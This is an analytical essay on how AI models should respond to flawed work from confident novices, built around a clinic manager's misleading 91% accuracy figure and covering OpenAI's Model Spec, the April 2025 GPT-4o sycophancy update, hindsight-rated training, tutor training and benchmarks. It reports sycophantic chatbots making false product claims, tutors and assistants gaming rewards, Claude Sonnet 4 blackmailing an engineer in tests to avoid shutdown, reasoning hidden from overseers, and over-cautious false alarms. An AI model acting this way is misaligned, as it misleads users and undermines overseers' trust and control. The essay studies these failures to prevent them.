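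Joshi also argues for caution because pieces of evidence bear on one another, and interfering with someone's reasoning on one question can distort it on others. Avoiding this takes an exceptionally good grasp of the situation, which few paternalists have. While the manager is working out a hint, she may be telling her board that the method works. She may also have dropped a correct hunch about the bus because the program didn't account for it.

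Bullock argues that epistemic paternalists face a dilemma over whether better beliefs are valuable because they improve a person's wellbeing or valuable in their own right. Both answers cause problems in the manager's case. If a statistics lesson is meant to improve her wellbeing, it has to be weighed against everything else that might do so that evening, such as sleep. If understanding is valuable in itself, it's unclear why the assistant should put that value ahead of what she asked for.

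Most of these difficulties disappear if the assistant asks the novice whether she wants the answer or would like to work it out. The question takes a few seconds to read, and if she chooses to work it out, nobody has imposed anything on her. People given the choice may take the answer, as the Turkish students with the unrestricted chatbot usually did. A school can reasonably make that choice for its pupils, but an adult who turns down a lesson mostly bears the consequences herself, so the decision should be hers.

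### Stakes and harm to other people

Her choice carries less weight when other people bear the cost. Dworkin (1971), in *Paternalism*, defines paternalism roughly as interference with someone's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's own good. He examines the negative half of John Stuart Mill's principle, which is that a person's own good never justifies compelling them. An assistant that presses the manager for her patients' sake is doing something different, and Mill's objection doesn't apply. (It isn't compelling her either, since she can close the window.)

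Suppose she plans to double-book the slots of patients the method predicts will miss their appointments. Whenever a prediction is wrong, two people turn up for one slot, and neither agreed to have the method tested on them. The assistant then has good reason to ask how she will use the predictions and to state the flaw in the first sentence of its reply. It should also refuse to write that the method is "validated". If she is only curious, mentioning the flaw once, clearly, is enough.

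Publishing the paper falls somewhere between the two. Ballantyne points out that trespassers can mislead bystanders and take up the time of experts who have to refute them. The curl team has a lot of experience with the second problem.

Under the formula, higher stakes alone don't justify warning people more readily. If b and c both grow tenfold, the threshold c/(b + c) stays the same. It falls only when a missed warning becomes worse relative to a false alarm, and sometimes higher stakes make a false alarm relatively worse instead. For example, if a warning stops someone from reporting a real security flaw in curl, the flaw stays in a program that people use all over the world.

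Higher stakes do make it more worthwhile to check the work. Suppose p = 20%, b = 4 and c = 1, so that warning everyone and warning nobody both give a net gain of zero. An assistant that could identify and warn only the users who needed it would gain 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 per user. If the time and trouble of identifying them amount to a loss of 2 per user, checking isn't worthwhile. With ten times as much at stake, the gain is 8 and the loss is still 2, so checking is worthwhile. When patients are involved, the assistant should therefore spend longer testing the method before commenting on the manager's confidence.

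### OpenAI's Model Spec

AI developers have had to settle some of these questions in writing. OpenAI gives each rule in its Model Spec a level of authority. Nobody outside the company can override rules at the top two levels, root and system. The lower levels, in descending order, are developer (for companies that build products on OpenAI's models), user and guidelines.

The difference between the bottom two levels matters most here. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default such as truthfulness, while context alone can change a guideline. The table lists the relevant defaults from the October 2025 Model Spec.

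| Default | Level | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the same standards to similar cases | Root | Nothing a user or developer writes |
| Don't flatter users or agree just to please them | User | An explicit instruction |
| Don't lie or deliberately withhold important facts | User | An explicit instruction |
| Express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does | Guideline | An instruction or the context |
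| Briefly point out conflicts with the user's long-term goals | Guideline | An instruction or the context |
| Don't be condescending | Guideline | An instruction or the context |
| Don't make personal comments that the user didn't ask for | Guideline | An instruction or the context |

These defaults favour an honest verdict on the manager's draft. When people ask for criticism, OpenAI wants the assistant to be a "firm sounding board", and it doesn't want factual answers to change because a user has stated an opinion. In one example, a user asks about a haiku that ignores the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern, and OpenAI marks a reply as a violation because it praises the poem without mentioning the pattern.

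The guidance on uncertainty discourages blanket caution. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. An assistant that knows why the 91% is misleading should therefore explain why to the manager directly, and hedge only on questions like whether the method would work across town.

A warning about the manager herself fits less well, because it would be a personal comment she didn't ask for, and OpenAI wants assistants to avoid "over-explaining or diagnosing". In another example, a user announces that they got into law school, and OpenAI disapproves of a reply that asks whether they feel ready for the work.

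Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should assume by default that users' long-term goals include learning and truth-seeking, which is a reason to teach them. But OpenAI also wants the assistant to deliver a finished product that people can use immediately rather than a partial one, and to respect users' decisions once they understand the concern. If a developer sets up a mathematics tutor to give only hints, a student can't get the full solution by telling it to ignore its instructions. No developer has set such a limit for the manager, so the assistant should give her a direct answer if she asks for one.

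An example about computer code is a good model for the manager's case. A user in a chat asks the assistant to add type labels to a short program that also seems to contain a bug. OpenAI wants the assistant to add the labels, change nothing else and point out the bug. An assistant could likewise format the manager's references as she asked and tell her about the 91%.

The override rules leave some gaps. If the manager explicitly asks for nothing but encouragement, the assistant should normally comply under these rules. A developer could also instruct a writing app to praise every draft, and users may not see that instruction, though OpenAI warns developers that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies. The guideline on uncertainty is even easier to override. Two weeks of cheerful, confident messages might count as context for dropping the caveats, although the user-level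 rules against lying and flattery should still apply.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 reduced unnecessary caveats, and a revision of the Model Spec in August clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The manager's belief that 91% is a good score is such a premise. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so the document is better evidence of what the company wants than of what ChatGPT does.

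### Four replies to the clinic manager

The manager has asked whether her draft is ready to publish. An assistant that only warned her might write:

> Two weeks is a short time to learn statistics. Beginners often make mistakes they can't see, and talking it through with me may have made the subject feel more familiar than it is. I'd ask a statistician to read the draft before submitting it.

An assistant that withheld its endorsement might write:

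> I don't think it's ready. Your main evidence is that the method is right 91% of the time, but 90% of your patients attend, so predicting that everyone will come would be right 90% of the time. The draft doesn't show that the method can predict who won't come. I've read all nine pages, but I haven't run the code on your records. I can still help you with the other sections.

An assistant that wanted to teach her might write:

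> Let's test the 91% first. If you simply predicted that every patient would turn up, how often would you be right? You can work that out from your own records. Given that figure, what do you think the program adds?

The warning contains good advice about the statistician, but it would be the same if the draft were excellent. It gives the manager nothing to check, and she can dispute only the assistant's opinion of her. If a statistician had sent the same draft, the warning would make no sense, but the other two replies would still apply.

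The second reply gives her a reason she can argue with. If she had included only patients with a history of missing appointments, and just 60% of them attended, she could point that out in one line and the assistant would have to change its mind. However, the reply doesn't tell her what to do next.

The teaching reply lets her discover the problem herself, which may help her remember it. But she may work out that the simple rule scores 90%, see that her program scores 91%, and conclude that her program is better. The assistant would then have to explain the problem, which it could have done at the start.

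A combined reply might be:

> Not yet, because your 91% doesn't show that the method finds the people who stay away. Nine in ten of your patients attend, so predicting that everyone will come would already be right 90% of the time. I should have told you that when I first gave you the figure. To check whether the method finds them, you could look at the appointments we set aside for testing and count how many of the missed ones the program flagged, and how many patients it flagged who came anyway. I can write the code for this or talk you through it. I can't tell whether the method would work at another clinic, so I suggest asking a statistician to read the draft before you submit it.

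The two counts matter because very different programs can be right 91% of the time. Patients miss about 100 of 1,000 appointments. One program might flag 10 patients, all of whom miss their appointments, so it is right about those 10 and the 900 who come, or 910 in total. Another might flag 110 patients, of whom 60 miss their appointments and 50 come. It is right about those 60 and the other 850 who come, which is also 910. The first program finds a tenth of the missed appointments, and the second finds more than half.

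In the combined reply, the assistant admits its part in the mistake and recommends a statistician because of a specific gap in the evidence, without mentioning the manager's inexperience. But she loses the chance to find the flaw herself, so this reply would be a worse choice for someone who had asked for a lesson. It is also the longest of the four, and if she is busy she may read only the first two words, though these contain the verdict.

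If she does the counting and finds that her program catches 60 of every 100 missed appointments, the assistant should tell her the result is promising and help her rewrite the paper around it.

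## Training an assistant to respond this way

The combined reply to the clinic manager opens with "Not yet", and the usual way of training assistants may discourage such openings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT:

1. It starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text.
2. It trains the model to imitate good replies, written by people or by other models.
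3. It gives the model prompts, scores the replies and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and the score is the reward.

The reward combines several signals, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Users' approval is unreliable when they can't judge the reply, and a paid rater who knew no more statistics than the manager would judge it no better.

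### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

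A small change in the weights given to correctness and approval can lead training to favor flattery. Suppose, for example, that an honest reply scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. If approval makes up 55% of the reward and correctness the rest, the honest reply earns 0.725 and the flattering one 0.675. If approval makes up 65%, those totals are reversed, and training makes flattery more common.

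OpenAI didn't catch the problem in its checks before the release. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company relied on the users' reaction instead. Two days after the release, it realised this was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

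OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and didn't publish how much each change contributed. It also said the ratings were often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A company could therefore keep asking users what they think, but at a later point.

### Rating advice after its consequences

When the manager gets the honest reply, she doesn't know what would have happened if she had submitted the draft. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that an immediate rating is partly a prediction of how well the advice will turn out. The advice influences that prediction, so a chatbot can get a better rating by raising people's hopes. They propose showing raters the consequences before they rate the advice, and simulating those consequences where waiting for real ones would be slow or harmful.

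They tried this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping version, training worked like this:

1. A simulated customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table of three products and their features, but the customer can't.
2. The customer questions the chatbot and then buys one of the products or nothing.
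3. A language model simulates the outcome, such as the customer finding out that the television isn't 8K.
4. The simulated customer compares two such visits and picks the better one.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to reply as it did in the preferred visit.

Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots without the third step as a baseline. They used 10,000 comparisons to train for each task. The chatbots ran on two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and the outcomes.

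Each purchase got a score for its real value to the customer. A product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8. As training on immediate ratings went on, customers' satisfaction rose while the value of their purchases fell below zero. In one case where no television was 8K, a chatbot trained this way claimed that two were, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none were.

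Two hundred people then used one chatbot or the other for imaginary purchases. They rated it from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the product met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

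The first row is the most worrying for a company that relies on thumbs-up ratings, because people rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned the outcome. The study used only ten scenarios and replies prepared in advance, but the later differences are large.

Training on shopping tasks had less effect on sycophancy in general. On a separate benchmark, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the model trained with hindsight scored 0.667.

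Hindsight would be harder to simulate for the manager's draft than for a television purchase, because a television's resolution is listed in a table, while someone has to work out what is wrong with the 91%. Liang and colleagues correctly point out that even an inaccurate simulation gives the chatbot no incentive to distort its advice, since the simulated facts don't depend on what it tells the customer. But a simulator that missed the flaw would show reviewers accepting the manager's paper, and would reward the assistant for calling it ready.

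Hindsight can also miss false alarms. In the study with people, those who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products. Similarly, if an assistant talks the manager out of a sound method, she may never find out that it would have worked, so she can't rate the advice lower. A simulation for novices would have to show them what they gave up. Liang and colleagues trained one version with full information about outcomes, which is closer to this.

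### Tutors trained on simulated students

A chatbot can give excellent advice on buying a television without teaching the buyer anything about televisions. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for teaching. They trained their tutor, based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,000 mathematics problems, with another language model as the student. The tutor held eight conversations of up to 16 turns for each problem, and training favoured replies from the conversations that received higher rewards than the others.

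After each conversation, the simulated student answered the problem several times. Let s be the share of those answers that were right. Language models acting as judges also checked whether the tutor had given away the solution and whether it had been helpful. The reward was:

- s, if every judge accepted the conversation
- s − λ, if any judge rejected it

The researchers choose the penalty λ. Suppose a tutor gets s = 1 for giving the solution away and s = 0.4 for only hinting. With λ = 0.5, giving it away earns 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 from hinting. With λ = 0.75, giving it away earns only 0.25, so hinting is the better strategy.

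The next table gives results on 500 new problems. A judge from a different model family decided whether the tutor gave away the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in student's success (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o, told to act as a tutor | 33.1 | 35.2% |
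| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, Google's tutoring model | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With no penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in nearly nine out of ten conversations. With a low penalty, it sometimes followed the rule in form only, asking questions like "2+3=?" that left the student nothing to work out.

The training only slightly reduced the tutor's own scores on standard tests. A version with a stricter rule fell from 86.8% to 86.1% on one set of mathematics problems and from 75.4% to 73.6% on a harder one. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues conclude that their method preserves problem-solving ability. But they also report that on a separate tutoring benchmark, problem-solving accuracy fell from 87% to 79% for the λ = 0.75 tutor, which they describe as balanced. Training a model to imitate the accepted conversations lowered accuracy further, to 77%.

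The same benchmark tested whether a tutor could find and correct a student's mistake. The untrained model and the λ = 0.75 tutor each corrected 4% of mistakes, so the tutor had learned to hold back answers but was no better at correcting errors. The manager needs an assistant that can find the error in her draft before it decides how to hint at it.

The simulated student's answers were also closer to assisted than to unaided performance, because it answered the same problem it had just discussed and could still see the conversation. In the Turkish trial, the unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores and lowered exam scores, so a reward based on practice scores would have favoured the wrong tutor. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test on new problems would measure learning better.

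Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, looked only one step ahead. At each point in a tutoring conversation, they collected possible replies from a human tutor and three language models. One program predicted the probability that the student would answer the next question correctly after each reply, and GPT-4o rated the reply's teaching quality, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They averaged the two numbers to get the reply's overall score. When two replies' scores differed by more than 0.1, they trained the tutor, built on Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer the higher-scoring one. The 9,662 pairs came from conversations in which paid workers acted as tutors and GPT-3.5 acted as the students.

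Students' predicted chance of answering correctly was 65% with the trained tutor, compared with 49% with GPT-4o and 45% with the human tutors. The trained tutor and GPT-4o had almost the same teaching score. GPT-4o classified 97% of the trained tutor's replies as free of false statements, up from 82% for the model before training. This check doesn't test whether the tutor can still solve hard problems.

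The tutor got these results mainly by asking easier questions. One student was confused about the profit on strawberries bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 a half dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit on each half dozen and asked for the total. The trained tutor asked, "If \$50 is for 12, how much is \$50 divided by 2?" That might be the right next step for someone who is stuck, but a tutor that always asked such questions would teach little, even though it would score well.

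The program that produced the 65% figure also supplied half of the training score, so some of the gain may come from the tutor learning what that program scores highly. Two university students preferred the trained tutor's replies to GPT-4o's, but they barely agreed with each other about which replies would lead to a correct answer. Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students the most significant limitation of their work.

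Another way to shape a tutor is to adjust the model's internal activity. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) does this with steering vectors learned from tutoring dialogues, for different styles of tutor.

### Sound and flawed versions of the same work

All of these problems had known answers, and the student always knew there was something to learn. To train an assistant for the manager's case, developers would need examples of finished work by people who think it is sound. They could build a set in which each contribution appears four times:

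- a sound version from someone who says they are new to the field
- the same sound version from someone who says they are an expert
- a flawed version from the novice
- the same flawed version from the expert

The manager's draft could be one of the contributions. The flawed version would rely on the 91% figure. The sound version would also report that the method finds 60 of every 100 missed appointments, and would claim only what that result supports. The correct verdict on each version is the same whoever sends it, though the assistant may explain more to the novice.

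Without this pairing, a model could learn to judge drafts by the writer's expertise. Suppose 70% of novices' drafts and 30% of experts' drafts are flawed. A model that objected to every novice and endorsed every expert would be right 70% of the time without reading any of the drafts. In the paired set, it would be right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

Developers should vary the polish of the writing independently of the quality of the work, so that the model can't treat good prose as a sign of good work. They also need to include some contributions that nobody can check from a conversation, such as the gardener's eggshells, where the correct answer is that the assistant can't tell. When an author's experience would normally matter, as with a claim to have kept test data separate, both authors should supply the code that separates it.

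If another AI model inserts every error into the training drafts, the assistant may learn to recognise signs of editing instead of the errors themselves. To avoid this, developers could start from a flawed draft half the time and repair it, so that edited drafts are as likely to be sound as flawed. Specialists would still have to check the sound versions, because the assistant would learn to endorse any error left in them.

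Some examples should also begin midway through a long conversation in which the assistant has already praised the idea. In others, the author should dispute the assistant's verdict. The assistant should reconsider if the manager replies with a relevant fact about her data, but not if she replies that her friends love the idea.

### A reward and how a model could game it

With such a set, developers could score each conversation with a simple reward:

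R = V + 2G − F

V is 1 if the assistant's verdict on the work is correct and 0 if it isn't. G is the increase in the share of questions the user answers correctly without help on a comparable test. F is 1 if the assistant raises a false alarm and 0 otherwise. If the assistant correctly tells the manager that her draft isn't ready, and her score without help rises from 40% to 60%, the reward is 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. If it rejects a sound draft and teaches her nothing, the reward is −1. The weights are only for illustration.

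The following table totals V − F over 100 drafts, excluding learning. The last row describes an assistant that catches 90% of the flawed drafts and endorses 80% of the sound ones.

| What the assistant does | 70 flawed, 30 sound | 50 flawed, 50 sound |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to every draft | 70 − 30 = 40 | 50 − 50 = 0 |
| Endorses every draft | 30 | 50 |
| Judges each draft | 87 − 6 = 81 | 85 − 10 = 75 |

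A model gets the most reward by judging each draft individually, but early in training it may not be able to do that. If most of its examples are flawed, it can get more reward by discouraging everyone than by endorsing everyone. In the balanced set, endorsing everyone gets more reward, because the model is penalised for false alarms but not for endorsing flawed work. Adding a matching penalty for endorsing flawed work would remove that advantage.

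Each part of the reward also invites its own tricks:

- To raise V, the assistant could find a trivial fault in every flawed draft and be right for the wrong reason, or write a verdict so vague that the program scoring it accepts it either way. Developers could require a clear verdict that names the main flaw.
- To raise G, it could coach the user on the test questions, or discourage her before the first test so that she starts from a low score. Users should take the first test before they meet the assistant, and the assistant shouldn't see either test. If weak learners give up and leave, the average gain of those who stay will look better, so the ones who leave should count too.
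- To keep F at zero, it could stop objecting or turn every objection into a question, such as "Have you thought about how many patients attend anyway?" The scoring has to go by what the reply implies about the work.

G is the hardest part to measure. Measuring it with real people is slow, and training needs thousands of conversations. A simulated student is faster, but a language model that isn't being trained learns only from the text in front of it, so it loses what it learned when the conversation is removed. Developers could leave the conversation in place and test the model on a different problem, so that copying an answer wouldn't help. Before relying on the simulation, they could check whether it reproduces the Turkish result.

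Rewarding G also gives the assistant a reason to teach people who only want an answer. If the manager says she doesn't want a lesson, the developers should leave G out of the score for that conversation.

### Whether the training would carry over

An assistant could do well on thousands of paired drafts and still flatter someone who mentions a theory while discussing a recipe. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem with older Claude models. In fictional tests, the models could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 used such means in 22% of trials.

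The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar situations. This lowered the rate only to 15%. Choosing the examples with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training worked even worse. The rate fell to about 3% when the replies also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of that data.

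They then tried conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. These looked much less like the test, since the assistant had no decision of its own to make. Yet 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the test-like examples, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered, because the rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles for it.

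These were experiments on ethical behaviour, so applying them to novices' drafts is speculative. They suggest that the paired examples should include the reasons for each verdict. Developers could also add conversations in which the user has to respond to a novice. For example, a statistician might ask how to tell an enthusiastic colleague that his analysis doesn't work.

Reading about principles first may change what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles they were meant to follow, then on examples of behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could learn different values, depending on the documents. So a model that had read why an assistant should judge the work might learn to do that from the paired drafts, while one that hadn't might learn only to be wary of drafts.

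Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, is less optimistic that such training carries over to new situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the weak results Kutasov and colleagues got from their first examples and makes their advice data look like an exception. Lindsey's assessment is also more recent, so a developer should expect the paired training to have narrow effects until tests in other fields show otherwise.

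Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An assistant might therefore go easier on professors without saying so. Developers could detect this by comparing its verdicts on identical drafts, but probably not by reading its explanations.

AI agents may soon do much of this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods for ten problems, including sycophancy, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The best methods reduced the problems significantly, including on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in longer conversations. These methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents optimized for scores on public benchmarks, so to train an assistant to respond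 well to the clinic manager, they would first need a benchmark that includes people like her.

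## Measuring whether an assistant responds well

An assistant could explain exactly what is wrong with the 91% figure, and the clinic manager could submit her draft anyway. Developers therefore have to measure both what the assistant says and what happens to the person who reads it. The replies are much easier to measure, because a program can send a model thousands of prepared messages and have another model grade its answers. Most existing benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with a rule for scoring them) work this way.

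### Four benchmarks and what they leave out

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested how well 25 models support people's ability to shape their own future. Two of the six behaviours they measured, encouraging learning and correcting misinformation, are relevant here. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote simulated user messages, and the researchers kept a varied set of 500. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded the replies by deducting points from ten.

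In the learning test, the user asks for guidance without the answer. In one example, a student asks why a measure of fit keeps getting worse as they add variables to a statistical model, but doesn't want the assistant to explain it directly. A reply loses seven points if it gives the answer and four if it asks no guiding questions. The average score was 33.5%, and the typical reply explained every step and then stated the answer. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 62.0%, and GPT-5 scored 42.9%. Both models date from 2025, so these scores are out of date.

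The misinformation test is closer to the manager's case. The user sends a paragraph of facts, one of them false, and doesn't ask for anything. Models averaged 39.6%, and most developers' models typically neither corrected the false statement nor repeated it. But every paragraph contains an error, so the test can't measure how often a model "corrects" a paragraph that was right. The learning test has a different limitation, because its users ask to be taught, which the manager didn't do. An assistant that answered everybody with hints would do well on it, which may be one reason to heed Sturgeon and colleagues' warning that developers shouldn't train models to maximise these scores.

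*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested whether models "prove" false statements. GPT-5-mini turned problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into 501 false but plausible theorems, which a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad checked. When asked to prove them, GPT-5 produced a "proof" 28.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 33.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 70.1%.

Some of this is probably inability rather than sycophancy. On proof problems, GPT-5 went along with 21% of the false theorems when it could solve the original problem and 47% when it couldn't. Petrov and colleagues reply that Qwen3-4B, one of the weaker models, argued against the false theorems in 97.7% of cases when asked to disprove them. That shows the model argues for whichever side the user names, but not that it could identify the correct side on its own. A neutral question, such as whether the theorem is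 true, would test that better and be more like the manager asking whether her draft is ready.

The best models have since improved a great deal. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a harder successor that now uses claims that recent research papers have refuted. On the August 2026 edition, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, sometimes did.

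Neither test measures how often a model rejects a true theorem. A model that rejected every theorem would never be counted as proving a false one. Petrov and colleagues also gave the models the original problems, but only to see whether they could solve them.

Spiral-Bench, by the researcher Sam Paech, tests how models respond as a user slides into delusion. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, it consists of 30 conversations of 20 turns each. The model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker", and GPT-5 grades every reply. A model scores higher for contradicting the user, calming things down and suggesting professional help, and lower for flattery and supporting delusions. In the first results, from 2025, GPT-5 scored 87 out of 100 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

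*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) lists the benchmark's conversation types and its nine grading criteria. One conversation type is developing a theory, as Allan Brooks did. None of the criteria penalises an assistant for contradicting a user who is right. The manager's mistake about a percentage is also much more ordinary than anything the seeker comes to believe.

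OpenAI's own benchmark is the broadest of the four. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scores each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if its median score is 6 or 7. In the March 2026 results, GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model tested, 87%.

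The benchmark has fewer than three conversations per clause, so an overall score of 87% provides very little evidence of how a model handles flawed work from a confident novice. Guo and Wolfe describe the benchmark as a low-resolution view and its conversations as simple and everyday. OpenAI has separate, more targeted tests for truthfulness and sycophancy.

### Sound and flawed work in the same test

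Developers could test an assistant on paired drafts like those proposed for training it, as long as they don't use the same drafts for both. Researchers already use two-sided tests to study refusals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes a test of 26 models on harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful. A model gets credit for refusing the harmful requests and answering the harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything gets no credit on the harmless requests.

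Suppose a test contains 100 flawed contributions from novices and 100 sound ones. Assistant A objects to 90 of the flawed ones and 40 of the sound ones, while assistant B objects to 75 of the flawed ones and 5 of the sound ones. On a benchmark of flawed work alone, A would score 90% and B 75%, so a developer would choose A. An assistant that objected to everything would score 100% on that benchmark.

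The results change if most of the work people send is sound. The table shows the same rates applied to 1,000 contributions, 10% of which are flawed.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to the 100 flawed contributions | 90 | 75 |
| Objections to the 900 sound contributions | 360 | 45 |
| All objections | 450 | 120 |
| Share of objections that are right | 20% | 62.5% |

When A objects, the work is really flawed only one time in five, so users would probably learn to ignore its objections. A catches 15 flaws that B misses, but it also raises 315 more false alarms, or 21 for each extra flaw. A is therefore the better assistant only if missing a flaw is more than 21 times as bad as raising a false alarm. That might be true for a method of double-booking patients, but it's unlikely to be true for a question about eggshells and tomatoes.

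If 70% of the contributions were flawed, A would catch 105 more flaws than B and raise 105 more false alarms, so it would be the better choice whenever a missed flaw is worse than a false alarm. Since nobody knows what share of novices' work is flawed, developers should publish both rates instead of combining them into one score, so that anyone can work out the result for the share they expect.

A hundred sound contributions are also too few. If B objects to 5 of them, its true rate of false alarms could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. In the example with 1,000 contributions, 81% of B's objections would be right if the rate were 2%, but only 43% if it were 11%. The test needs many more sound contributions than flawed ones.

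As in training, an objection to a flawed draft should count only if it names the main flaw. Developers should also report results for novices and experts separately. B's rate of 5% on sound work could be an average of 9% for novices and 1% for experts, which would mean that B's responses depend on who sent the work.

### Simulated users and AI graders

A developer who wants to test whole conversations usually has another model play the novice, so the results depend on the character it plays. *AI Induced Psychosis*, a 2025 investigation published on the Alignment Forum, found that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly with the seeker character from Spiral-Bench but quite well with the investigation's own characters. A test for novices would need many kinds of novice, including some who are shy and some who are right. Anthropic's Bloom tool generates varied scenarios for any behaviour a researcher specifies,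 and its scores correlate strongly with human judgments.

Even a varied set of simulated novices has problems. A model playing the clinic manager can probably explain why 91% is unimpressive and has to act as if it couldn't. It may admit its mistake after one hint, when the real manager would need three or would defend her program. It also hasn't spent two weeks of evenings on the draft, as she has.

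Real transcripts avoid some of this. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and took 589 excerpts averaging about 19 messages. At each user message, they gave a new model the conversation so far and graded its reply. The next message always came from the original transcript, whatever the new model replied. The method can therefore show that a model gave a better reply, but not whether that reply would have changed the person's mind.

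In the original transcripts, 86% of the graded replies showed the delusional behaviours the researchers were looking for, such as endorsing a false belief. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o, the model behind most of the transcripts, its rate was 50.3%. They had picked stretches in which the chatbot behaved badly, so even the same model was likely to do better on a second attempt. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6% with 50.3% than with 86%, and the difference is still large.

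Adding 100 earlier messages to a conversation raised the rate of delusional behaviour in the chatbot's replies by about four percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how the chatbot had behaved in those messages. A test of the manager's draft should therefore present it both in a new conversation and after two weeks of friendly ones. Moore and colleagues note that their method leaves out the memory features of real chatbots, which can carry material from one conversation into the next.

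Graders also make mistakes. The AI grader in DelusionEval matched people's labels 77.9% of the time. If a grader with 78% accuracy, equally likely to err in either direction, counted the false alarms in the paired test, it would count about 25 for B instead of 5 and about 44 for A instead of 40. The gap between the two assistants would shrink from 35 to about 20.

Graders are more accurate when they have the correct answer. BrokenMath gave its grader the original problem along with the false version, and the grader agreed with human labels 95% of the time. A specialist should likewise give graders of the paired drafts a note identifying the flaw or confirming that there isn't one.

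Whether a reply encourages learning is harder to judge, because people disagree about it. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to grade some of the same replies as o3, across all six behaviours. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average person was 0.58, while one person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. So o3 matched average opinion more closely than a single person did. But most of these people weren't teachers, and average opinion may be wrong about what helps someone learn.

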